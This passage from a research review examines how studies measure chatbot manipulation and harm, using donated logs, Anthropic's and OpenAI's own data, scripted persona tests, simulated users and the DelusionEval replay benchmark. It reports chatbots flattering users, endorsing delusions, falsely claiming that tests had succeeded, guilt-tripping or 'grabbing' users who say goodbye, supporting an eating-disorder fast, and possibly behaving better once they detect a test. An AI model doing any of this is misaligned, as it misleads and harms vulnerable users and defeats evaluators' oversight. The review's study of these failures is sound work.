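ρ is the correlation between u and ε, and σ is the standard deviation of ε. φ(z) is the height of the standard normal curve at z, and Φ(z) is the area under the curve to the left of z, which is the person's predicted chance of donating. λ is about 0.8 for a donor with a 50% predicted chance and about 1.8 for one with a 10% chance. It is higher for the second donor because a person who donates despite a low predicted chance probably has a strong unmeasured reason. In the simplest version of the method, researchers calculate λ for each donor and add it to the outcome equation as another variable.

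This works best when a variable affects donation but has no other connection with the outcome. Zhang and colleagues' well-being analysis had no such variable, since all five characteristics in the selection equation also appear in the outcome equation. That makes it hard to tell whether age, for example, is related to well-being directly or only seems to be because it affects who donates. The model can separate the two only through the curve in λ, so its results depend heavily on the assumption of normal distributions.

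The estimates show signs of this problem. The interval for β₀ runs from 0.61 to 6.71, about 12 times as wide as in the corresponding survey analysis of all 1,131 people. A sample one-fifth the size would by itself widen the interval only about twofold. The selection equation also omits intensity, self-disclosure and well-being, three of the clearest predictors of donation.

The researchers offered everyone $20. Randomly offering some people $10 and others $40 would have helped them estimate how far the choice to donate distorted the findings, because the amount would have affected who donated but could hardly have affected how lonely people already were.

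The negative association between companionship and well-being probably doesn't depend on the correction, because it also appears in both survey measures, which cover both donors and non-donors. The correction doesn't adjust simple percentages, such as the 80.3% of donated sessions that involved emotional or social support, or account for which conversations each donor chose to share.

### Working back from donors to users

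The effect of selection on a percentage is easier to calculate. If a fraction p of users is harmed, and harmed users are k times as likely to donate as others, then:

harmed share of donors = k × p / (k × p + 1 − p)

Suppose 1,000 of a chatbot's million users are harmed, and harmed users are 50 times as likely as others to donate their logs (5% compared with 0.1%). Researchers would receive logs from 50 harmed users and 999 others. About 4.8% of donors would be harmed users, nearly 48 times the true rate. Recruiting ten times as many donors in the same way would narrow the margin of error but leave the estimate at about 4.8%.

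A researcher has the opposite problem, because they see the 4.8% and have to work back to the population. The answer depends almost entirely on k, which they usually don't know:

| How likely harmed users are to donate, compared with others | True rate of harm if 4.8% of donors are harmed |
|---|---|
| One-fifth as likely | 20% |
| Half as likely | 9.1% |
| Equally likely | 4.8% |
| 10 times as likely | 0.5% |
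| 50 times as likely | 0.1% |
| 200 times as likely | 0.025% |

The ratio of harmed users' donation rate to other users', k, is probably much closer to 1 in studies that pay ordinary users than on a page that asks for harmful experiences. Nguyen and colleagues found visible harm in 10.5% of their Replika and Character.AI transcripts. Treating each transcript as one user, the true rate would be about 5.5% if harmed users were twice as likely to donate, and 19% if they were half as likely. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 6% to 18%, so even a modest difference in willingness to donate adds about as much uncertainty as the small sample does.

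For Moore and colleagues' 19 logs, the calculation can't even start, because they kept only logs that contained delusions.

### Anthropic's 1.5 million conversations

Company-held logs can show how common a behavior is across all conversations, which donated logs can't, because a company can sample from everyone who uses its chatbot, including people who would never volunteer their logs. The Center for Humane Technology criticizes how companies control access to this data but calls it the least biased type there is.

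Sharma and colleagues, a team of four that included two Anthropic researchers, analyzed about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could give someone false beliefs or value judgments that aren't really theirs, or lead them to act against their own values. They measured potential because a transcript rarely shows what a person truly values or does afterwards.

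Models, rather than researchers, read the conversations. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed those with little relevance, such as purely technical work, and those in which the user had malicious intentions. A larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest from none to severe on each kind of potential and described what happened in them. Software grouped these descriptions into clusters, and a model summarized each cluster without quoting anyone at length.

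Anthropic's summary of the study gives these approximate rates per conversation:

| Type of potential | What counts as severe | Severe | Moderate | Mild |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | Claude confirms a delusion or fabricates information | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 60 |
| Value judgment distortion | The user systematically leaves moral judgments to Claude | 1 in 2,100 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 70 |
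| Action distortion | The user leaves many decisions and actions to Claude | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 47 |

These figures don't measure how often Claude manipulates users. Two of the three types depend largely on what users hand over to Claude, and Anthropic stresses that users usually asked for the verdicts and scripts they got. The third type, reality distortion, is closer to manipulation. It most often occurred through sycophantic validation, in which Claude confirmed what users already suspected, and outright fabrication was rare.

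In most of the moderate and severe cases of reality distortion in the Claude conversations, the distortion grew during the conversation as users sought validation, got it and built on it. Much the same pattern appears in Allan Brooks's ChatGPT log. Nobody volunteered the Claude conversations, so donor selection can't explain the pattern there.

Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe potential of some kind in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of use. An overall rate therefore depends heavily on how much of a chatbot's use is programming. A companion app could have a much higher overall rate than Claude even if its replies in personal conversations were no worse.

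The researchers also looked for signs that the potential had become real, such as a user writing that they had sent a message Claude wrote and regretted it. They found such signs for false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and for actions in 0.018%. These are probably underestimates, since someone who regrets a message has little reason to go back and tell the chatbot.

The rates of severe cases are less certain than they look. Sharma and colleagues report that more than 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but on a four-level scale, a model that rated every case mild would be within one level on all but the severe ones. Rating a moderate case as severe also counts as agreement within one level. If the model did this with even one in ten moderate cases of reality distortion, those mistakes could account for about half of the severe total. Sharma and colleagues also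 warn against treating the rates as precise.

### Thumbs up, thumbs down

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so the researchers studied long-term change using conversations that users had rated. Pressing thumbs up or thumbs down shares the full conversation with the company, so this collection also depends on who chooses to contribute.

The sample covers more than 500,000 of these conversations from late 2024 to late 2025. For each of the three types, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share fell below average when users showed signs of having acted against their values or adopted judgments that weren't theirs. The share stayed above average when users showed signs of having adopted false beliefs, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false.

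Companies use people's preferences to train chatbots, so if users reward replies that mislead them, training could produce more such replies without anyone intending it. Anthropic tested a preference model, a system that scores replies during training, on 360 invented prompts designed to draw out disempowering answers. Choosing the replies it scored highest barely changed the rate of such answers, so the model didn't simply reproduce users' apparent preference for them or correct for it.

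Moderate and severe potential became more common in the rated conversations over the year, with a sharp rise around June 2025, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. But the increase took several months, which a new model alone wouldn't explain. People were also discussing more personal subjects, though the rate rose within those subjects too.

Changes in who rates conversations could by themselves raise the share with disempowerment potential. Suppose 20 of 1,000 rated conversations have disempowerment potential and 500 are complaints about wrong answers or broken code. If a better model reduces those complaints to 100, the total falls to 600 and the share rises from 2% to 3.3%, even though the count is still 20. Sharma and colleagues raise this possibility and don't claim to know what caused the increase they found. The increase is a reason to measure the trend in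 ordinary conversations, but it isn't good evidence that Claude's behavior got worse.

### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

OpenAI has published rates by user as well as by message. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many people show certain signs in a given week. The last column gives the numbers Platformer calculated from ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users at the time.

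| Possible sign | Weekly users | Messages | People per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The rows overlap, so adding them would count some people more than once. For suicide, the message figure is broader than the user figure because it includes implicit signs. OpenAI says it had to accept some false positives to catch a useful share of real cases, and that the estimates may change a lot as its methods improve.

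A weekly rate of 0.15% doesn't show how many people are affected over a year. The yearly figure would also be 0.15% if the same people showed signs of emotional attachment every week, and about 7.8% if they were different people each week. The actual figure is somewhere in between, and OpenAI would need to follow users over time to measure it.

These figures also describe users, not how often ChatGPT answered them badly. OpenAI reports that an update reduced replies that fell short of its standards by 65% to 80% in recent traffic, depending on the subject, but it doesn't say how common those replies were before. A 70% reduction could be a fall from 50% to 15% or from 1% to 0.3%. The company also publishes scores on difficult test conversations, but says the error rates there don't represent ordinary use.

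*OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (Geo News, 2026) is a Reuters account of OpenAI's first report on teen use, published in October 2026. Teenagers averaged less than 15 minutes a day, and fewer than 2% used ChatGPT for more than three hours without stopping. In nearly half of the conversations where a break reminder appeared, the teenager took a break or ended the chat within five minutes. These figures measure usage, so they don't update the 2025 estimates of distress. Despite the low average, there may also be a small group of very heavy users, who matter most for this question.

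### What outsiders can't check

Anthropic chose what to count, and its categories include a user's dependence on Claude but no separate measure of pressure to keep talking. It also used its own model to grade its chatbot. Sharma and colleagues published their prompts and rating scales, so other researchers can criticize the definitions or apply them to donated logs, but they can't rerun the analysis on the original conversations.

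Anthropic published unflattering results, including the higher approval ratings, so the study is less likely to have been merely good publicity. But a company decides which studies to start and which to release. The Center for Humane Technology adds that outside researchers who depend on a company's goodwill may hesitate to publish findings that embarrass it.

Sharma and colleagues rated each conversation separately, partly for privacy reasons, so their ratings can miss a pattern that spans many conversations. Someone who asks Claude every evening whether their partner is lying might produce a hundred conversations that are each rated mild. A donated account export would show all of them in order. Anthropic's rates also cover only one week of Claude use, and other chatbots behave differently and attract different people.

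### Which findings survive selection

A single genuine log is enough to show that a behavior occurs, however the donors were selected. ChatGPT told Brooks that its tests had succeeded when they hadn't, and this would be true even if he were the only user it had happened to.

Even when donors are unrepresentative, their logs also preserve the order of events, provided they hand over the whole conversation. A log can show that a companion chatbot declared its love before the user mentioned romance, or that a chatbot dismissed a doubt after the user raised it. But if the donor has cut the opening messages, in which they asked for a love story, the log will wrongly suggest that the chatbot brought up romance first. Researchers can also use a complete log to calculate rates for that one person, such as how often the companion objected when they said goodnight.

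Links between characteristics are less reliable. Suppose 20% of users are lonely and 20% have a chatbot that claims to be sentient, with no connection between the two. Users with one or both characteristics have a 50% chance of donating, and everyone else has a 10% chance. Out of 1,000 users, 100 people whose chatbot claims to be sentient will donate, and 20 of them (20%) will be lonely. Among the 144 donors whose chatbot makes no such claim, 80 (56%) will be lonely. A reader of the donated logs could conclude that chatbots claiming sentience protect people from loneliness, when the difference comes entirely from who donated.

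Researchers can't use donated logs to estimate how common a behavior is among all users unless they know how the chance of donating depends on that behavior. Chatbots claimed or implied sentience in 18 of Moore and colleagues' 19 logs, but this could be true whether one user in ten or one in ten thousand encounters such claims.

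## How do donated logs compare with scripted persona tests?

Researchers who can't get logs from a representative group of users can hold the conversations themselves. In a scripted persona test, testers or software play an invented user and record the chatbot's replies. For example, to test whether companion chatbots object when a lonely user makes plans with friends, researchers might invent a 24-year-old who has just moved to a new city, script this person's messages, and repeat the conversation many times on several products. People or a language model then classify the replies.

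Researchers can write the user's lines in advance so every product receives the same words. But a fixed script soon stops making sense because its later lines can't respond to what the chatbot has written. Many researchers therefore use a simulated user, a language model that plays the human side of the conversation. Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026), in *VERA-MH*, used one to test how chatbots respond to people who may be suicidal. They rejected fixed scripts as unrealistic, and human actors as expensive, hard to scale and ethically questionable.

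In a scripted persona test, researchers know the total number of conversations. If a chatbot objects to the user's plans in 30 of 100 conversations, its rate is 30%. Researchers can't calculate a rate from 30 donated logs showing the same behavior, because nobody knows how many similar conversations took place. Researchers running a scripted test can also change one thing at a time, such as the persona's age, and see whether the replies change. Other teams can repeat the procedure.

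A chatbot's failure rate in scripted tests depends on which personas the researchers invent. Belli and colleagues' 100 personas are 30% high risk, 30% medium, 30% low and 10% no risk. By contrast, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of suicidal planning or intent. A chatbot's failure rate with Belli and colleagues' personas is therefore very different from its rate with the public.

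### What companion apps do when users say goodbye

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) used real conversations, a scripted test and experiments to study what happens when a user tries to leave. They first checked whether users say goodbye at all, because the question would hardly matter if people just closed the app. To do this, they searched three collections of real conversations for 60 expressions such as "goodbye" and "gtg."

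A goodbye appeared in 615 of 2,650 conversations (23.2%) on Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in 2,399 of 20,810 (11.5%) on Flourish, a wellness companion. The rate was 11.8% in an earlier experiment in which 314 people talked to a companion chatbot every day for a week. Longer conversations contained more goodbyes, which the researchers took as a sign that engaged users are more likely to say one. Part of this increase would occur regardless of engagement, because they searched whole conversations and a longer one has more places for a match.

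They then sent 200 goodbyes to each of six companion apps. GPT-4o played the user for four messages, responding to the app each time. The researchers next sent a goodbye chosen at random from a list, such as "I think I'll log off now," and recorded the app's reply. No real user sent these goodbyes, although the paper's abstract calls them "real farewells." Two of the researchers coded the replies and agreed on almost all of them.

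| App | Manipulative replies to 200 goodbyes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 118 | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 114 | 57.0% |
| Replika | 62 | 31.0% |
| Character.AI | 53 | 26.5% |
| Chai | 27 | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0 | 0% |

The widely quoted average of 37.4% leaves out Flourish. With all 1,200 goodbyes included, the average is 31.2%. Chance could move an individual app's rate by up to about 7 percentage points either way.

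The most common tactic, in 34.2% of the manipulative replies, was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Friends do this too, and it's debatable whether "You're leaving already?" exploits anyone's judgment. Exploitation is clearer in the 21.1% of manipulative replies where the chatbot implied that leaving would hurt it, and in the 13.4% where it described physically restraining the user, such as by grabbing their arm.

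On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers talked to randomly chosen popular characters, so some of the possessive replies may come from a character's written description. Donated Character.AI logs have the same problem.

### Do these replies keep people talking?

The audit couldn't answer this because GPT-4o played the user and had no real reason to leave. De Freitas and colleagues therefore recruited American adults to talk for 15 minutes with Jessie, a chatbot they had built on GPT-4, and included 1,161 of them in the analysis. Each participant then said goodbye and received one of six replies at random. They could leave at once or continue for up to ten minutes.

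| Jessie's reply to the goodbye | Further messages (average) | Further seconds (average) | Effect on messages (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plain, friendly goodbye | 0.23 | 16 | Comparison group |
| It has one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 | 1.31 |
| It grabs the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 0.61 |
| It complains that it got no answer | 1.46 | 55 | 0.67 |
| The user is leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 | 0.53 |
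| It exists only for the user | 0.93 | 42 | 0.43 |

The last column is Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread within the groups. For the "one more thing" reply, *d* is (3.60 − 0.23) / 2.57, or 1.31, a very large effect by the usual standards.

Participants were randomly assigned to different replies, so the experiment can show that the replies caused the differences, which a log can't show. The paper's headline claim is that manipulative goodbyes increase engagement up to 14 times, but the comparison group sent almost no messages, so the absolute increase was small. The strongest tactic added about three messages and 80 seconds.

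In many of the extra messages, participants were also just repeating that they were leaving. The researchers read 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, and in 75.4% of them the participant said again that they were leaving. In 42.8%, participants were polite, including some whom Jessie had "grabbed" by the arm.

The comparison reply ended the conversation, while the others gave people something to answer. A harmless question about the user's evening might also have led to an extra message or two. The experiment shows that these tactics keep people chatting longer than a simple goodbye does, but it doesn't show how much of the effect comes from manipulation.

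Curiosity explained much of the effect of "one more thing," and anger explained some of the extra messages in all the manipulative conditions. Enjoyment and guilt explained none of the increase. De Freitas and colleagues had doubted that guilt would matter in a single conversation with a stranger. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, "one more thing" worked equally well after five minutes of chat and after fifteen. Both chats were too short to show much about how the tactic affects someone who has talked to the same companion every night for a year.

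In a final experiment, 1,137 people read one of the exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app. The arm-grabbing reply raised the average from 45.6 to 73.8 on a 100-point scale. The "One more thing" reply left it about the same, at 43.0, although people found it more manipulative than a neutral reply. If users of real apps react similarly, the most effective tactic may be one that few people complain about, so collections of posted screenshots would tend to miss it.

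### Why the order of methods matters

The real conversations showed that people do say goodbye to chatbots, so the audit tested a situation that occurs in practice. The audit then showed how commercial apps reply, so the experiments could use wording from real products. With invented wording, the experiments would have shown only that an invented message can delay people. The experiments were still needed because the audit alone could not show whether the apps' replies made any difference.

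The study doesn't show how often companion conversations contain a manipulative reply to a goodbye. It found goodbyes in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations and manipulative replies to 37.4% of goodbyes, but these figures come from different sets of products, so multiplying them to get 4% to 9% doesn't give a reliable estimate. Flourish is the only app that appears in both parts of the study, and its rate of manipulative replies was zero.

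Donated logs could show how a chatbot replies when a real user says goodbye and what that user does next. If Character.AI users say goodbye about as often, the 4,664 sessions that Zhang and colleagues collected would contain roughly 500 to 1,100 of these exchanges.

Neither the audit nor the experiments show that any company intended this behavior. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that Flourish's clean record reflects its focus on well-being, but they leave open how the behavior arises in the other apps.

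### Replika and nine invented users

Juneja and Lomidze (2026), in *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, tested how Replika responds to people at high risk. They used nine personas: a man and a woman for each of depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and eating disorders, and one "incel," a man in an online subculture built around resentment of women. Three language models drafted descriptions of the personas, and a clinical psychologist picked the most suitable.

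Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash played the personas. The researchers chose it partly because it stayed in character without refusing to continue. As a check, they had each persona fill in standard questionnaires for its condition, and all scored in the severe or clinical range. A second model reviewed each message before it went to Replika and sent it back for rewriting if it didn't fit the persona.

Each persona first spent about 40 exchanges getting to know a Replika set up as a boyfriend or girlfriend. The persona then went through nine scenarios of up to 15 turns each, four written for its type and five used for all personas. This produced 1,674 exchanges, which GPT-5 labeled as harmful or not.

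The researchers report that 15.2% of Replika's replies were harmful, but their breakdown by type adds up to 14.2%.

| Persona type | Harmful replies | Scenario with the highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Eating disorder | 26.6% | Making up for eating, and fear of others' judgment (62.5% each) |
| PTSD | 14.5% | Substance use (56.2%) |
| Depression | 11.6% | Withdrawal from other people (46.9%) |
| Incel | 7.5% | Violent fantasy (31.2%) |
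| Anxiety | 7.3% | None (0% in all four) |

The last column covers only the scenarios written for each type. Its percentages come from very few conversations. The 62.5% is probably 20 of 32 replies to two personas. The 1,674 exchanges also seem to include the getting-to-know phase. If so, the harmful share in the scenarios alone would be about 18%.

GPT-5 agreed with human labels on 86.8% of 250 replies, but if about 15% of those replies were harmful, a labeler that never flagged anything would have agreed with them on about 85%.

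A chatbot's reply can be harmful without being manipulative. When a persona with an eating disorder planned to skip food for a day, Replika dangerously agreed and promised to help it stick to the plan. Replika told a depressed persona, "You don't need anyone else. I'm here for you," which is much closer to manipulation.

Juneja and Lomidze repeated the test on Character.AI and found that 35.7% of replies were harmful, more than twice Replika's rate. But in the goodbye audit, Replika did slightly worse than Character.AI. The situation a researcher tests can therefore change which product looks more dangerous.

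To estimate a rate for real users, researchers would need to know how common each situation is:

overall rate = sum over all types of conversation of (share of that type × harmful rate for that type)

Suppose 3% of a chatbot's conversations resemble those of the eating disorder personas and have a harmful rate of 27%, and the other 97% have a rate of 1%. The overall rate is then 0.03 × 27% + 0.97 × 1%, or about 1.8%. Tests can supply the harmful rates, but the share of each type of conversation has to come from real conversations, preferably a random sample of company-held logs.

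### The same model in the app and outside it

Most automated tests, including Belli and colleagues', send messages directly to the model through its programming interface instead of through the app that people use. The app may add its own system prompt, safety filters and memory, so its replies can differ from those in the tests.

Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, tested GPT-4o and GPT-5, each in the app and through the programming interface. They used 14 opening messages about conspiracy theories, signs of mania or psychosis, and pseudoscience, which made 56 conversations in total. The language model Kimi K2 played the user for 20 turns. For the app conversations, research assistants copied every message across by hand.

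Two assistants graded each reply for four bad behaviors, including sycophancy and reinforcing delusions, and four good ones, including pushback and suggesting outside help. They rated the strength of each instance from 1 to 3.

GPT-4o's score for bad behavior was nearly twice as high through the API as in the app, where it suggested outside help 40 times as often. GPT-5 behaved slightly worse in the app than through the API. In the app, GPT-4o's score was three times GPT-5's, though GPT-5 still averaged nearly one instance of sycophancy per reply.

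This matters for the goodbye audit because De Freitas and colleagues reached Chai and Flourish through programming interfaces and the other four apps by other means. Chai and Flourish had the two lowest rates, which may be a coincidence, but someone should repeat those 400 goodbyes in the apps themselves.

Kirgis and colleagues also compared their October 2025 results with results from the same 14 openings that August. Through the programming interface, GPT-5 showed about ten times as much bad behavior as good in August. In October, good behavior outweighed bad by a similar factor, though the model's name hadn't changed. Researchers can easily rerun a scripted test, but they may be unable to reproduce its result once a company has updated the product. Donated logs preserve what the chatbot wrote at the time, and their dates can help researchers spot changes that aren't reflected in the model's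 name.

The samples were small, and the two assistants' grades for individual behaviors correlated at only .41. Kirgis and colleagues also used ChatGPT's temporary chat setting to keep conversations separate, so they couldn't test the effect of memory. Allan Brooks talked to ChatGPT for about 300 hours, far longer than any 20-turn test.

### Do simulated users behave like real ones?

In one of Kirgis and colleagues' conversations, the simulated user agreed to call a crisis line, then kept messaging ChatGPT as it described riding in an ambulance and arriving at the hospital. A real person's log would probably have a gap during those events.

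Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, made the most relevant systematic comparison, because one of their four topics was emotional well-being. They had 530 people from 52 countries talk to four versions of a chatbot. GPT-4o then played each person, using a profile that included their demographics and values, and held its own conversations with the same chatbots. A language model scored both sets of users from 1 to 10:

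| Trait of the user's messages | Real users | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy toward the chatbot | 1.18 | 3.41 |
| Treating the chatbot as a friend | 2.22 | 4.43 |
| Unprompted self-disclosure | 2.54 | 3.93 |
| Naturalness | 7.28 | 2.27 |

The simulated users were also much more alike than the real ones, most of all when discussing their emotional well-being. The chatbots' sycophancy scores were 0.41 points higher with simulated users than with real ones.

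Kirk and colleagues then looked at how each side influenced the other. In simplified form, their model of the chatbot's sycophancy is:

chatbot's score at turn *t* = a + b × (user's score at turn *t* − 1) + c × (chatbot's score at turn *t* − 1)

With real users, more flattery from the user tended to precede more flattery from the chatbot (b = 0.151), but with simulated users it tended to precede less (b = −0.084). The chatbot's influence on the user was positive in both cases. A researcher who relied on these simulated users could miss the mutual escalation that matters most in a delusional spiral.

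The simulated users ranked the four chatbots in the same order as the real people, so simulation may be good enough to show which products are worse. It predicted individuals' choices poorly, picking a person's favorite 32.3% of the time, compared with 25% by guessing. GPT-4o is also an old model, and Kirk and colleagues note that better ways to simulate users now exist.

Newer models also have problems simulating users. In *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, Huang (2026) took WildChat conversations in which the chatbot had clearly challenged or endorsed a user's belief, had several language models write the user's next message, and compared their versions with what the real user had written.

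Real users pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements. The main simulator, a version of GPT-6, pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases. Huang measures the mismatch with a stance gap:

D = (simulated rate after a challenge − simulated rate after an endorsement) − (real rate after a challenge − real rate after an endorsement)

This gives (27.1 − 27.1) − (20.5 − 8.2), or about −12 percentage points. A simulator that reacted to disagreement as strongly as real users do would score zero, even if it pushed back more often than they do overall.

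The simulator mainly reacted to whether the chatbot was right. When the chatbot endorsed a belief that a language model judged incorrect, the simulated user objected 58% of the time, compared with 12% for real users. In one conversation, a user argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the chatbot agreed with part of the argument. The real user then repeated the claim, while the simulated user corrected it. A simulated user that corrects its own false beliefs does not represent someone in a delusional spiral well.

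Other simulators did better, with a stance gap close to zero for another GPT model and slightly positive for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, but all three pushed back far more often than people did. Huang therefore recommends checking each simulator separately. Language models did all the labeling, and the conversations were general chat, so the figures may not carry over to companion chatbots.

Researchers have found similar differences in practical tasks. In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) compared seven user simulators with about 1,000 real conversations, 62 of them on mental health. Real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation. The six simulators that relied on instructions alone wrote between 309 and 2,102 words, gave more praise and disclosed more about themselves. A model trained on real users' messages was closer to real users overall,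 though it wrote only 90 words.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested only shopping assistance. Changing the model that played the customer moved the assistant's success rate by up to 9 percentage points. Simulated customers predicted results with an average error of 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English and 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English. Simulation can therefore underrepresent some groups, as selection bias does in donated logs.

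Some researchers simulate both sides of the conversation. In *CompanionSim*, Anthis, Díaz and Shelby (2026) had a language model write 2,240 short conversations, using messages from sources such as WildChat and the Replika forum on Reddit as style examples. This let them vary one chatbot behavior at a time without exposing anyone's private chats, though they acknowledge that the results may not match the mix of real conversations. Readers liked and trusted the chatbots less when the chatbots acted like companions, for instance by validating the user's feelings or claiming a personal bond. But these readers were reacting to a stranger's invented chat, and someone attached to a companion might react very differently.

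None of these studies compared simulated users with real people in long relationships with companion chatbots, where manipulation could do the most damage.

### Models that recognize a test

A model may also behave differently because it detects that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could tell test prompts from real ones by reading the internal activity of each of six open-weight models. It scored above 0.7, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models therefore contain this information, but the result doesn't show that they use it to behave better.

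The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, distinguishes two ways of measuring this awareness: counting how often a model mentions, unprompted, that it is being tested, and asking it directly to tell tests from real use. The institute's researchers argue that some awareness may be unavoidable when a test involves a high-stakes task that nobody yet gives to a model. This is less of a problem for companion chatbots, because real users write to them about loneliness and suicide. The simulated user's polished prose and constant gratitude seem more likely than the topic to give the test away.

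The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often the model mentions being tested during safety tests and during real use. The rates were similar except in one test, which tried to bypass the model's safeguards. The report cautions that a model can recognize a test without mentioning it. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) instead asks models to sort 746 transcripts into tests and real use. Some of the real transcripts come from ShareChat, a collection of user-shared conversations.

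If a model behaves better when a conversation looks like a test, a clean result on a scripted test is weak evidence that the product is safe. A bad result is more informative, though the model might also treat an obvious test as harmless fiction and play along. Donated logs mostly avoid this problem because the chatbot was answering a real user. Replay tests, which give a new model the opening of a real conversation, keep the user messages realistic, but the model may still respond as if it were a test.

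The table compares donated logs with scripted persona tests that use no human participants.

| Question | Donated logs | Scripted persona tests |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | Can't give a rate for all users unless researchers know how donation depends on the behavior | Give a rate for the chosen personas and situations, which needs real-world shares to become a rate for all users |
| Cause | Show the order of events, but rarely what caused them | Can show what changes the chatbot's replies, but not how replies affect people |
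| Realism | Real users and the real product, though often with missing context | Invented users, sometimes a different interface, and a risk that the model detects the test |
| Repeatability | Others can recode the same log if they can get access, but can't rerun the conversation | Others can rerun the procedure, but the product may have changed |
| Long relationships | Can cover months or years if the donor shares a full history | Usually cover tens of messages |
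| Cost to privacy | High for donors and for the people they mention | Almost none |

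## Can donated logs be replayed to test newer chatbots?

A chat log records how one version of a chatbot behaved, and the company may have replaced that version before anyone reads the log. Most of the chatbot messages in the logs of the 19 people who reported harm came from GPT-4o, so those logs can't show how a later model would have answered the same people. One way to find out is a replay test, in which a newer model continues the real conversations.

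### How DelusionEval works

Moore and colleagues built DelusionEval, a replay test released in August 2026, from the logs of 18 of those 19 people. They cut the conversations into overlapping windows of up to 20 messages. For each of 16 codes for chatbot behavior, they started with the windows with the most messages matching the code. They used GPT-5.1 to rate whether each window made sense on its own and clearly showed the behavior. Eight researchers then read the best candidates and kept up to 50 per code. This left 589 different windows, some used for more than one code.

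Suppose a window begins with a user's message, GPT-4o's reply and a second message from the user. The replay goes like this:

1. The new model sees only the first user message and writes a reply.
2. GPT-5.1, acting as the judge, scores that reply from 0 to 10 for the code. The new model never sees the reply again.
3. The new model then sees the first user message, GPT-4o's original reply and the second user message, as though it had written GPT-4o's reply itself. It answers, and the judge scores that answer.
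4. This continues until the last user message in the window.

As in the original coding, a reply counts only if its score reaches the code's cutoff. The model's result for a code is then:

score for a code = (replies at or above the cutoff) / (all replies scored in that code's windows)

For example, suppose the code is "endorses a delusion", the cutoff is 7, and there are two windows. The judge gives the three replies in the first window 8, 2 and 9, and the five replies in the second 1, 7, 0, 3 and 2. Three of the eight replies reach the cutoff, so the score is 37.5%. The formula counts every reply equally, so longer windows weigh more. Averaging the two windows' rates (67% and 20%) would instead give 43%.

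The judge, GPT-5.1, agreed only moderately with people who had coded messages by hand. Its kappa with the human majority was .509 for these 16 codes, slightly below the .562 for Gemini, the original study's annotator. But running one model through all the windows cost only $34 to $228, and other researchers can apply for the windows under Stanford University's *DelusionEval Data Use Agreement* (2026).

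### How newer models scored

The table gives rounded results for the original transcripts and six of the models. Some totals are calculated from the published results for individual codes. Each code was counted only in the windows chosen for it, so the results aren't rates for ordinary conversations.

| Model | Sycophancy | Delusional behavior | Relationship behavior | Facilitates harm | Discourages harm |
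|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original transcripts | 62% | 86% | 67% | 12% | 25% |
| GPT-4o, rerun | 36% | 50% | 36% | 7% | 22% |
| GPT-5.4 | 21% | 16% | 11% | under 1% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 27% | 28% | 27% | 3–4% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38% | 64% | 41% | 9% | 20% |
| Grok 4.20 (non-reasoning) | 36% | 70% | 53% | 12% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10% | 13% | 8% | 1% | 5% |

Some of the behavior in these categories is milder than the category names suggest. For example, one model congratulated a user on 30 days of sobriety, and the judge gave the reply 10 out of 10 for affirmation, which counts as sycophancy. About two-thirds of GPT-5.4's delusional score comes from metaphysical themes. It endorsed an actual delusion in only 1.2% of replies, compared with 62.3% for Grok 4.20.

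GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 also differed clearly on the codes closest to manipulation. GPT-5.4 claimed a unique connection with the user in 0.9% of replies and dismissed counterevidence in 0.2%, compared with 25.2% and 6.9% for Grok 4.20. GPT-5.4 still made some striking claims. When a user recalled promising to make the chatbot feel things, it answered, "You made me feel what it means to be the one who is reset."

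Newer models weren't always better. Delusional behavior rose from 32% for GPT-4 Turbo to about 50% for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, then fell to 16% for GPT-5.4. Larger models weren't always better either. GPT-5.4 mini scored lower than both the full model and the smaller GPT-5.4 nano, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse than the smaller Flash-Lite. Letting GPT-5.4 reason at length before answering made no statistically detectable difference in any reported category. Qwen3.5-9B had the lowest sycophancy score but hardly ever discouraged harm, so a single overall ranking would be misleading.

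The newest models in the test date from the first half of 2026. Moore and colleagues' summary page lists no later models, so there are apparently no published DelusionEval results for GPT-6 or Claude Opus 5.5.

### Longer histories

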